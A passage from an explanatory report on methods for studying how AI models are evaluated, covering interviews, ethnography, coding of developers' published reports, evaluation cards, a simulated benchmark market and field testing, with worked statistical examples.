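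The team also discloses that its members come mainly from human-computer interaction and related fields and tend to see technology as sociotechnical. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey and interview study, states that three of its authors work on technical AI safety. Readers can use such disclosures to decide where to look for bias, but the disclosures do not correct it.

Other checks are better tests of a rival interpretation. Researchers can look for participants who do not fit the theme, show a draft to the people they interviewed, or ask an analyst with different sympathies to read the same passages. For the groundedness case, the best check would be to find out what the team did the next time it received a bad score.

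### Do benchmark scores inform decisions?

Hardy and colleagues found that people in research, product work and policy all used benchmarks to compare models but drew different conclusions from a higher score. In research, beating the benchmark was often enough. One participant said that a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. In product and policy work, a bad score could rule out a model, but a good one was rarely enough to decide whether to use it.

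Participants gave different accounts of how much benchmark scores affected decisions. A research engineer called a very poor score a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or hold one back, because of a benchmark. A scientist in product work got nervous when people told him that a benchmark showed something was ready to launch. These accounts can all be true of different workplaces, and a survey that reported only an average would hide the differences.

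Participants mostly blamed the difference between the tests and how the models would eventually be used. A doctoral student working on medical AI said that multiple-choice questions did not reflect how things work in a clinic. The scientist who worried about launches needed tests of his company's safety policy, which no public benchmark covered. An investor said public benchmarking had become "like propaganda". Many participants were building their own tests, and they also wanted people to try the models.

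Hardy and colleagues explain this with a theory of why people adopt new technology. Benchmarks were easy to run, widely accepted and well supported, but people in product and policy work did not expect them to provide enough useful information. The researchers recommend involving users and subject experts in designing benchmarks and stating clearly how to interpret the scores.

Participants described their own work in some detail, which is good evidence that people use scores in different ways. The paper's general statements need more care, because it says that all participants used benchmarks to compare models but also that some did not use benchmarks at all. Its appendix records 10 passages in which a score directly determined a decision, 14 in which it influenced one and two in which it had no influence. Because these are counts of passages rather than people, longer interviews could carry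 more weight, and the longest had nearly three times as many words as the shortest. Hardy and Reuel had also led a critical review of benchmark quality that year, so they already had a view on the subject.

### Results that lead to no action

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed people who mostly use other companies' models to build products, including a tool for writing up medical consultations and a voice assistant for cars. Twelve began with what they called "vibe checks", informal trials in which they judged the output by feel. Seventeen collected user feedback. Some looked at public rankings to choose a model, but none relied on a full set of standard benchmarks to evaluate the finished product.

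They described five kinds of difficulty:

| Difficulty | Participants who described it |
|---|---|
| Agreeing on what the evaluation is for | 10 |
| Defining what counts as good | 13 |
| Choosing a method | 13 |
| Technical and practical barriers, such as unreliable services and scarce experts | 10 |
| Turning results into improvements | 17 |

The researchers call the difficulty of turning evaluation results into improvements the *results-actionability gap*. One cause is that feedback can be valid but vague. A young Black woman who tried one team's chatbot found it patronising. The team accepted this but didn't know whether to change the instructions, the chatbot's persona or the length of its replies. Scores can be just as unhelpful. A designer said that a score of 4.6 out of ten doesn't help anyone improve a product if they don't know what caused it. The cause is hard to isolate because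 the model, its settings, the instructions and the software that finds relevant documents all affect both the answer and one another.

The study recommends planning evaluation from the start, keeping a log of what each change achieved, and changing one thing at a time. It bases this advice on teams it describes as successful. But several of the people it cites as examples of good practice also complain about the gap, and the researchers did not measure whether these people's products improved. Changing one thing at a time is still sound advice, because engineers in many fields find the cause of a fault that way.

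The finding that 17 of 19 people had trouble using their results is strong evidence that the problem exists in many kinds of company. The researchers added the code for this problem only after noticing how often the subject came up, so they probably did not set out to find it. The number is not an estimate for the industry, because the sample was not random. Even a random sample with this result would be consistent with a true share from 67 to 99 percent. Participants received no payment, only early access to the findings, which probably appealed most to people already interested in evaluation.

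The count also seems to include both teams that were unable to act on problems and teams that chose not to. One participant said that when they presented problems late in development, everyone answered, "Nope! We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." Better tools for tracing faults would help the team with the patronising chatbot but would do little for this one, which needed somebody with the authority to delay the release.

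The researchers also argue that vibe checks may be a necessary response to the unpredictability of language models, and not just a stage that teams will outgrow once they have better metrics. Finding out would require following the same teams for several years, but the interviews ran only from February to May 2025.

### What observation adds

An interviewer learns what people notice, remember and are willing to say. Participants may also want to appear competent, as Li and colleagues warned about their interviews with benchmark developers. Some knowledge is hard to put into words. Only three of the people who relied on vibe checks could explain fairly clearly what they did.

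*Testing in the Wild*, by Rooksby, Rouncefield and Sommerville, reports fieldwork on how people test ordinary software at a small software company, a life-sciences centre, an open-source project and a Scottish university installing a student records system. An earlier paper from the same fieldwork, *Cooperative Work in Software Testing* (Martin, Rooksby and colleagues, 2008), reports 30 days at the company over a year and 38 days at the Scottish university over eight months. The researchers watched, asked questions and made recordings, then examined examples in groups that included computer scientists and sociologists.

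During a test phase at the company, a programmer called Mick looked through a pile of cards on which a colleague had recorded problems and said, "Bloody hell, we're testing, not finding faults!" He was joking, and another programmer immediately asked about the faults, but the exchange revealed a real disagreement about what to do in the limited time available. In an interview, Mick might well have said that people test software to find faults.

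The same company tested whether its server could handle 5,000 connections at once. The programmers guessed that the customer had about 1,000 users. Five people were available to test, and each simulated 1,000 connections on their own computer. The total was comfortably more than the customer needed and small enough to test quickly. A reader of the test report would not see these reasons and might assume that the customer had asked for 5,000. An AI evaluation may give a model ten attempts at each task for similarly practical reasons.

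Researchers can also combine interviews with observation. A developer on the open-source project scrolled through a list of test results while a researcher interviewed him. He laughed that the project was failing 77 tests and that things had been broken "for months and months", and said that people get used to this. The project's leaders knew about the failures and intended to fix them eventually, which seems to distinguish this case from the normalisation of deviance. The list gave the researcher something to ask about, and the developer explained what it meant to the people who read it.

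People may behave differently when a researcher observes them, although this is hard to keep up for 30 days. The researcher also chooses which moments to report. Rooksby and colleagues present six examples from months of fieldwork, and readers cannot tell how typical these are. None of the work they describe was safety-critical, and only the Scottish university had professional testers. Their studies are useful to researchers of AI testing mainly as a guide to what to look for, such as how a team decides which tests to postpone.

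### Inside AI laboratories

There appears to be no published ethnography of evaluators at a leading AI developer or a government AI institute, but researchers have done fieldwork in related settings. Wu (2024), in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, observed a small AI laboratory from October to December 2023. The laboratory belonged to a non-governmental organisation that trains diplomats, and its developers were building a system to summarise conferences. Wu attended meetings, made two trips to the laboratory in Belgrade and recorded people with their consent. Wu thinks that interviews held afterwards and official documents leave out the alternatives that developers considered and why they rejected them.

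*Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (2026) draws on 53 interviews and over 100 hours of observation at an English social welfare organisation that was introducing a machine-learning tool to help prevent falls among older people. Data & Society's *The Craft of Science with AI* (2026) describes ongoing fieldwork among scientists who use AI, including arguments about validation that their published papers often leave out. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography of the AI safety community that covered online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Journalists have also reported from inside Britain's institute, as in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), but interviewing a director is very different from observing staff at work for months.

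Secrecy makes longer studies difficult. Nondisclosure agreements like those that covered METR's early work can stop people from taking part or from describing the events a researcher most needs to understand. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking about decisions instead of technical secrets. A tester may be able to explain who had authority to stop a run without revealing how the model attacked its target. Former employees may feel freer to talk, but agreements may still bind them, and some will have left after a dispute.

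A company that gives a researcher access may also want to approve the results. It can remove a customer's name or a working attack with little harm to the study, but cutting an embarrassing conclusion would defeat the study's purpose. The company and the researcher should agree in writing on what the company can remove before the fieldwork starts, and the researcher should publish those terms. Participants also need protection from their employer, which should not see the recordings or learn who said what.

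Employees can also do this research. Rheams (2024), a qualitative researcher at the software company Atlassian, planned to observe its support engineers while helping to build an AI assistant for them. Gillespie and colleagues, who called for sociological research on red teaming, work at Microsoft. An insider understands the jargon and can attend meetings that outsiders never hear about. But the employer pays the researcher's salary, colleagues may be afraid to criticise a shared project, and after a few years the researcher may stop noticing practices that would surprise a visitor. An outside collaborator who reads the field notes can help spot those practices, but the insider still depends on the employer for a salary.

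The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the access an ethnographer would want, but they are there to assess risk, so they have little reason to record a routine week. An ethnographer working under METR's terms at Anthropic could watch how staff handle ordinary alerts, ask them afterwards why they dismissed some and acted on others, and compare their answers with the company's logs.

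## Document coding, simulation and participatory testing

An ethnographer may need months to understand one team, so researchers who want to compare dozens of developers usually read what the developers publish. Some researchers simulate a market to try out rules that nobody has adopted, and others ask people who use an AI system at work to help test it.

### Coding what developers publish

*Document coding* turns texts into data. Researchers decide which documents to include, write rules for scoring them, have several people apply the rules and then analyse the scores. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used this method to find out who reports on the social effects of general-purpose AI models. They collected what developers published when they released 186 models, and 248 later sources, mostly papers and public rankings by outsiders.

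Sixteen volunteers scored the documents in seven areas, on a scale from 0 to 3:

- *0*: no evaluation reported.
- *1*: a vague mention, such as "we check for bias".
- *2*: a concrete result, such as a benchmark score, with little about the method.
- *3*: enough detail about the method and result for a reader to understand what the result means.

For environmental and financial costs, a developer could also earn a 1 by giving technical details, such as the type of processor, from which readers could estimate the cost.

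To check consistency, two people separately scored 390 items. They gave the same score to 333 of them (85 percent) and differed by more than one point on 15. Reuel and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement, but also gives large disagreements more weight than small ones. Alpha was 0.75 for the release reports and 0.83 for the later sources. This agreement is good enough to compare large groups of documents, but the ranking of two developers with only a few models each could depend on who did the scoring.

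Developers' own reports scored an average of 0.77 and outside sources 2.64. These averages are not fully comparable, because the researchers found the outside sources by searching for evaluations of each subject. A developer that left out bias received a zero, whereas a paper that didn't evaluate bias would not have been in the sample for that subject. About two-thirds of the scores for developers' release reports were zeros. Excluding them raises the developers' average to about 1.7, calculated from the published tables, so roughly half of the gap remains when developers do address a subject.

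### What the regression adds

Averaging the scores treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, which may be wrong. *Ordinal regression* uses only the order of the scores and estimates how much a factor, such as who wrote the report, changes the odds of a higher score. Reuel and colleagues grouped the reports by developer, country and region, so that many models from one company did not count as independent cases. Their analysis was also *Bayesian*, meaning that they began with broad assumptions about the size of each effect and updated them with the data. The result is a range of plausible values for each effect.

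The last column of the table converts their main estimates into ordinary odds.

| Area | Release reports that cover it | Outside evaluations found | Developers' odds of a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 | 38 times lower |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 | 51 times lower |
| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 386 | 106 times lower |
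| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 | 18 times lower |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 | 94 times lower |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 | 9 times lower |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0 | No clear difference |

Suppose an outside evaluation has a 90 percent chance of scoring at least 2, or odds of nine to one. If a developer's odds are nine times lower, its chance is about 50 percent, and if they are 106 times lower, its chance is about 8 percent. These figures have the same sampling problem as the averages, so they probably overstate the difference too.

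Reuel and colleagues write that the gap exists in all seven areas, but their main model supports this for only six. For labour, they found no outside evaluations to compare with. An outsider can test an AI model for bias by sending it prompts, but can't learn from its responses what the developer paid the people who labelled its data.

The average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. But across all developers, the average score for reporting on bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter.

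Ten interviews helped to explain the pattern. An employee of one company described bias as "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and another called the environment "a touchy subject" that companies avoid because they don't want to look bad. These are plausible reasons for developers to stop reporting something they had shown they could measure, but only five of the ten participants worked for companies. Under the interview guide, interviewers were also to show participants charts of the trends before asking about the causes. Participants were therefore explaining a pattern they had just seen, so their answers are weak evidence that it exists.

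The scores measure how fully an evaluation is described, so a badly designed bias test can score a 3 if its description is complete. The study also left out joint evaluations with bodies such as METR and the British institute, because these mostly dealt with other subjects, such as biological risks. Low scores therefore do not show that a developer does little testing overall.

### Cards for comparing evaluations

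Coders can score only what someone wrote down. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes the audit card, a standard summary of the circumstances of an evaluation. Evaluators would state who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. They would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings. An audit card for the hypothetical hacking test would show who chose the threat and how many attempts the budget allowed.

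Staufer and colleagues scored 20 existing reports from 0 to 2 on each item. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Only seven reports specified resources such as computing power or time, and none stated when its results would become out of date. The British and US institutes' report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2 for what they tested but 0 for selection and payment. Staufer and colleagues did not judge how well the evaluators carried out the tests.

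People rarely fill in new forms voluntarily, so *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that fills in much of the information from public databases. For each score, readers can see who reported it, which test settings are missing and whether other sources disagree. The collection covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

Combining the results revealed problems that no single report could show. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 groups of results where several organisations had used the same measure, the results differed by more than the project's 5 percent threshold.

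The finding on documentation is less certain. The typical benchmark had three of the 28 expected items of information (10.7 percent). But the software had a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Many of the others may be well described in papers the software did not draw on, so the low figure partly reflects gaps in its coverage.

There is little evidence yet that developers use either card. Reuel and colleagues write that most earlier formats "remain proposals on paper". Their own system has one field where developers can voluntarily state whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, and the completion rate for that field was 0.0 percent. Work to connect the system to platforms such as Hugging Face had begun. Some interviewees said it would save them time, but they were speaking to the people who had made it.

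System cards show that a voluntary format can spread and that developers can adopt it while leaving out much of what readers need. Anka Reuel of Stanford University worked on all three studies and on the interview study of benchmark users, so their findings about poor reporting are not independent of one another.

### Simulating the market for scores

Documents record what developers did under existing rules, but they can't show what would happen if every benchmark became secret. Researchers can simulate that change while keeping everything else the same.

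Dave and colleagues simulated six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, four kinds of funder, a news outlet and 51 groups of consumers over 40 monthly rounds. Each developer's model has a level of ability in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. In every round, developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. The evaluator then scores the models on up to 13 benchmarks, each of which weights the six abilities differently. Developers never see the weights, but they learn from their scores which abilities are worth improving. Consumers choose models partly by score, and funders put more money into successful developers.

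In one version of the simulation, language models made the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator, while in the other, fixed rules made them. Dave and colleagues ran the language-model version ten times under each condition and the rule-based version 50 times.

Their main measure is the published score minus consumers' satisfaction, giving the most weight to consumers whose needs best match the benchmark. The researchers can calculate satisfaction exactly because they set the consumers' needs and can read each model's true abilities, which nobody can do in a real market.

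They then compared a market in which every benchmark was public with one in which every benchmark was private. The private benchmarks weighted the six abilities somewhat differently from their public versions. This difference represents several reasons why private questions may not measure the same thing as public ones, such as models having memorised the public questions.

A hypothetical example shows why secrecy can help or harm. Suppose a model has an ability of 0.8 in reasoning and 0.5 in knowledge. A public medical benchmark gives knowledge 70 percent of the weight, so the model scores 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59. Doctors give knowledge 80 percent, so their satisfaction is 0.56, and the gap between score and satisfaction is 0.03. If the private version weights the two abilities equally, the score rises to 0.65 and the gap to 0.09, although the model is the same. If the public benchmark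 mainly tested reasoning instead, switching to equal weights would lower the score, because reasoning is the model's stronger ability.

When language models made the decisions, making the benchmarks private narrowed the gap on ten of the 13 benchmarks. It widened the gap on the other three, which test clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions, in all ten runs. When fixed rules made the decisions, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks. As a check, Dave and colleagues made the benchmarks private without changing the weights. Each gap then widened in between 40 and 70 percent of runs, about what chance would produce, so the change in weights probably caused the stable pattern.

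The researchers call the simulation a source of hypotheses because they chose the benchmark weights, the consumers' needs and the difference between public and private tests. Other choices change the result. If the analysis includes only the consumers who care most about safety, the gaps on four of the 13 benchmarks switch between narrowing and widening. If the market starts with a benchmark of specialist knowledge, the clinical and legal gaps never widen in the runs with fixed rules. The runs with language models agree with those with fixed rules, but this gives the result only limited support because both versions calculate scores in the same way.

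The simulation still produced results that its designers could not have predicted directly from their assumptions. Applying the public and private weights to the developers' starting abilities gave the wrong direction for three benchmarks. The final pattern appeared only after developers had spent several rounds improving the abilities that raised their scores.

An evaluator could test part of the hypothesis by giving real models the public and private versions of a knowledge benchmark and checking whether the models that reason better gain more on the private version. To find out whether the gap had widened, the evaluator would also have to measure how well the models served people who needed that knowledge.

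### Testing with the people who use the system

*Participatory testing* lets people who use an AI system or are affected by it help decide what to test and how to judge the answers. *Field testing* examines what happens when people use the system in their ordinary surroundings. Both can provide information about real users where the simulation relied on assumptions.

Watkins, Moss and colleagues, in *It Doesn’t Know Anything About my Work*, evaluated an AI assistant in a manufacturing setting by drawing on the expertise of the people who used it. They conclude that this showed more accurately how the assistant performed in practice and helped improve the assistant. That makes sense for this kind of work, because a technician who asks which part to fit first can judge whether the answer suits the machine in front of them, while an outside rater may know only that it sounds plausible. But the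 study covered one assistant in one setting, so it can't establish how much participation would improve tests elsewhere.

Computing can supplement the examples that workers provide. In *QA-TOOLBOX*, Manuvinakurike, Watkins and colleagues (2024) combined data generated by language models with representative examples of technicians' interactions. They found the task difficult for models, which had to understand written procedures and follow actions and objects in the right order. Generating questions takes little effort, but the questions can repeat a mistake from the examples many times, so technicians should check a sample of them.

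In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's immediate outputs (*first-order effects*) from the longer-term results of using it (*second-order effects*). A benchmark can show whether an assistant's answers are correct, but not whether technicians stop consulting the manual after six months or whether a factory trains fewer apprentices.

Schwartz and colleagues argue for a testing process but do not present a trial of it. Evaluators and the people affected first agree on the problem, the change they hope to see and what would probably have happened anyway, and they define the concepts they want to measure. Red teaming then looks for possible failures, and field testing measures to what extent those failures occur in regular use. In a factory, for example, a red team might discover that an assistant leaves out a safety step when a question is vague. A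 field test would count how often technicians ask vague questions and check whether they notice the missing step.

### Cost, speed and comparability

Field tests cost more per answer than benchmarks, but they can be smaller than critics expect. Suppose a factory wants to know whether an assistant cuts the share of faulty repairs from 20 to 10 percent. It needs about 200 repairs with the assistant and 200 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. At 15 minutes each, the 400 repairs would take 100 hours, and the technicians would have done most of this work anyway. The factory would need more repairs if a few technicians did them all, because one person's repairs tend to resemble one another. Rare or slow effects would take much longer to measure.

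The slowness of field testing is a more serious problem. A developer that plans to release a model in six weeks doesn't have time to find out what happens to apprenticeships, and the model may be obsolete by the time the results are in. Field testing therefore works better as a check by customers and regulators after release than as a condition for release. Some findings will also remain useful after the model is replaced. If technicians rarely check an assistant's answers, for example, the factory can take that into account when it installs the next version.

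*How public involvement can improve the science of AI* lists doubts about reliability, subjectivity and whether findings apply elsewhere among common concerns about participatory methods. Two factories have different machines and staff, so comparing their results can't fairly rank the models they use. Evaluators can partly solve this by randomly assigning two models to similar jobs in the same factory and adding a set of shared tasks to the local ones. They would still have to repeat the test elsewhere before recommending one model to everyone. The shared tasks make the test less realistic, but the local ones keep the rest of it close to ordinary work.

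### A study of shorter testing periods

News reports that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days raise the question of whether shorter testing periods change what system cards report. In interviews by Staufer and colleagues, experts thought testing time could affect quality and often conflicted with commercial pressure. The question suits a combination of methods, since nobody can answer it from system cards alone when so few evaluators report how long they had.

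The following hypothetical study would test whether a short testing period lowers a system card's average detail score by at least half a point on the scale from 0 to 3.

| Part of the study | Choice |
|---|---|
| Documents | System cards for 50 releases by five developers, in the version available on release day |
| Testing period | Days from testers' first access to a near-final model until its release, confirmed by at least two testers where possible |
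| Main outcome | Average detail across a fixed list of risks |
| Other outcomes | Number of attempts per task; tests with human participants; tests by outsiders |
| Comparison | Each developer's shorter testing periods against its own longer ones |
| Other possible causes | Size of the upgrade, release date, use of automation and new legal duties |
| Interviews | Twenty testers from releases that fit the pattern and releases that do not |

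Reuel and colleagues generally used the latest version of each document they could find, which made sense for their question. Doing the same in this study would hide the effect of a rushed release if the developer added the missing results a month later.

Comparing each developer with itself prevents a company that always writes long reports from distorting the result, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. A developer may allow less time for testing because a model is only a small upgrade, which also leaves less to report. The researchers should therefore compare upgrades of similar size and look for releases whose testing period changed for an unrelated reason, such as a delay in opening a data centre.

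Two coders who do not know the testing periods would score the documents. The researchers would publish their scoring rules and planned analysis beforehand, so that they could not choose a favourable outcome afterwards.

Suppose detail scores for the same developer typically vary by 0.5 points. With 25 releases in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would extend about 0.28 points either way. If cards from short testing periods scored 0.1 points lower, the interval would run from 0.38 points lower to 0.18 points higher. This would refute the hypothesis, because the whole interval falls short of a half-point drop. If they scored 0.4 points lower, the interval would run from 0.12 to 0.68 points lower. This would suggest that time matters, but would not show whether the effect is as large as predicted.

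Interviews would help to explain either result. Before showing anyone the results, researchers would ask testers which planned tests they had dropped, who had made the decision and what they had found too late to include. If scores had not fallen, testers might say that automation had saved time, or that they had run the same tests with fewer attempts. In the second case, readers would be getting equally detailed accounts of weaker evidence. Researchers could confirm this explanation if developers had published the number of attempts in the documents.

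### What stands in the way

A study like this needs people who can judge a model test, analyse ordered scores and conduct interviews. Schwartz and colleagues write that machine learning practitioners struggle to measure social concepts, and that computing and other disciplines find it hard to communicate with each other. Many organisations also lack the skills to turn user reviews and complaints into product changes. Coding, field testing and interviews can produce such material faster than an engineering team can interpret it.

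Reuel and colleagues' interviewees described similar obstacles. One cited a lack of research staff, and another called designing new evaluation methods "incredibly time consuming". An employee of a nonprofit wanted ways for people without technical training to translate their experiences for evaluators. Incentives are also a barrier. A company employee said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business results or are required by law.

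Schwartz and colleagues point out that both machine learning and the behavioural sciences have struggled to reproduce published results. Behavioural scientists responded with practices such as publishing their plans before collecting data, which AI evaluators could adopt without first agreeing on a theory of society. Machine learning researchers are also open to mixed methods in at least some cases, since one of their leading conferences accepted a paper by Reuel and colleagues in 2026 that combined document coding, regression and interviews.

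Developers hold most of the dates researchers need to study testing periods, so better training would not give researchers access to them. Developers could, with almost no effort, state in each system card the day testers first received the model and the day they had to stop.
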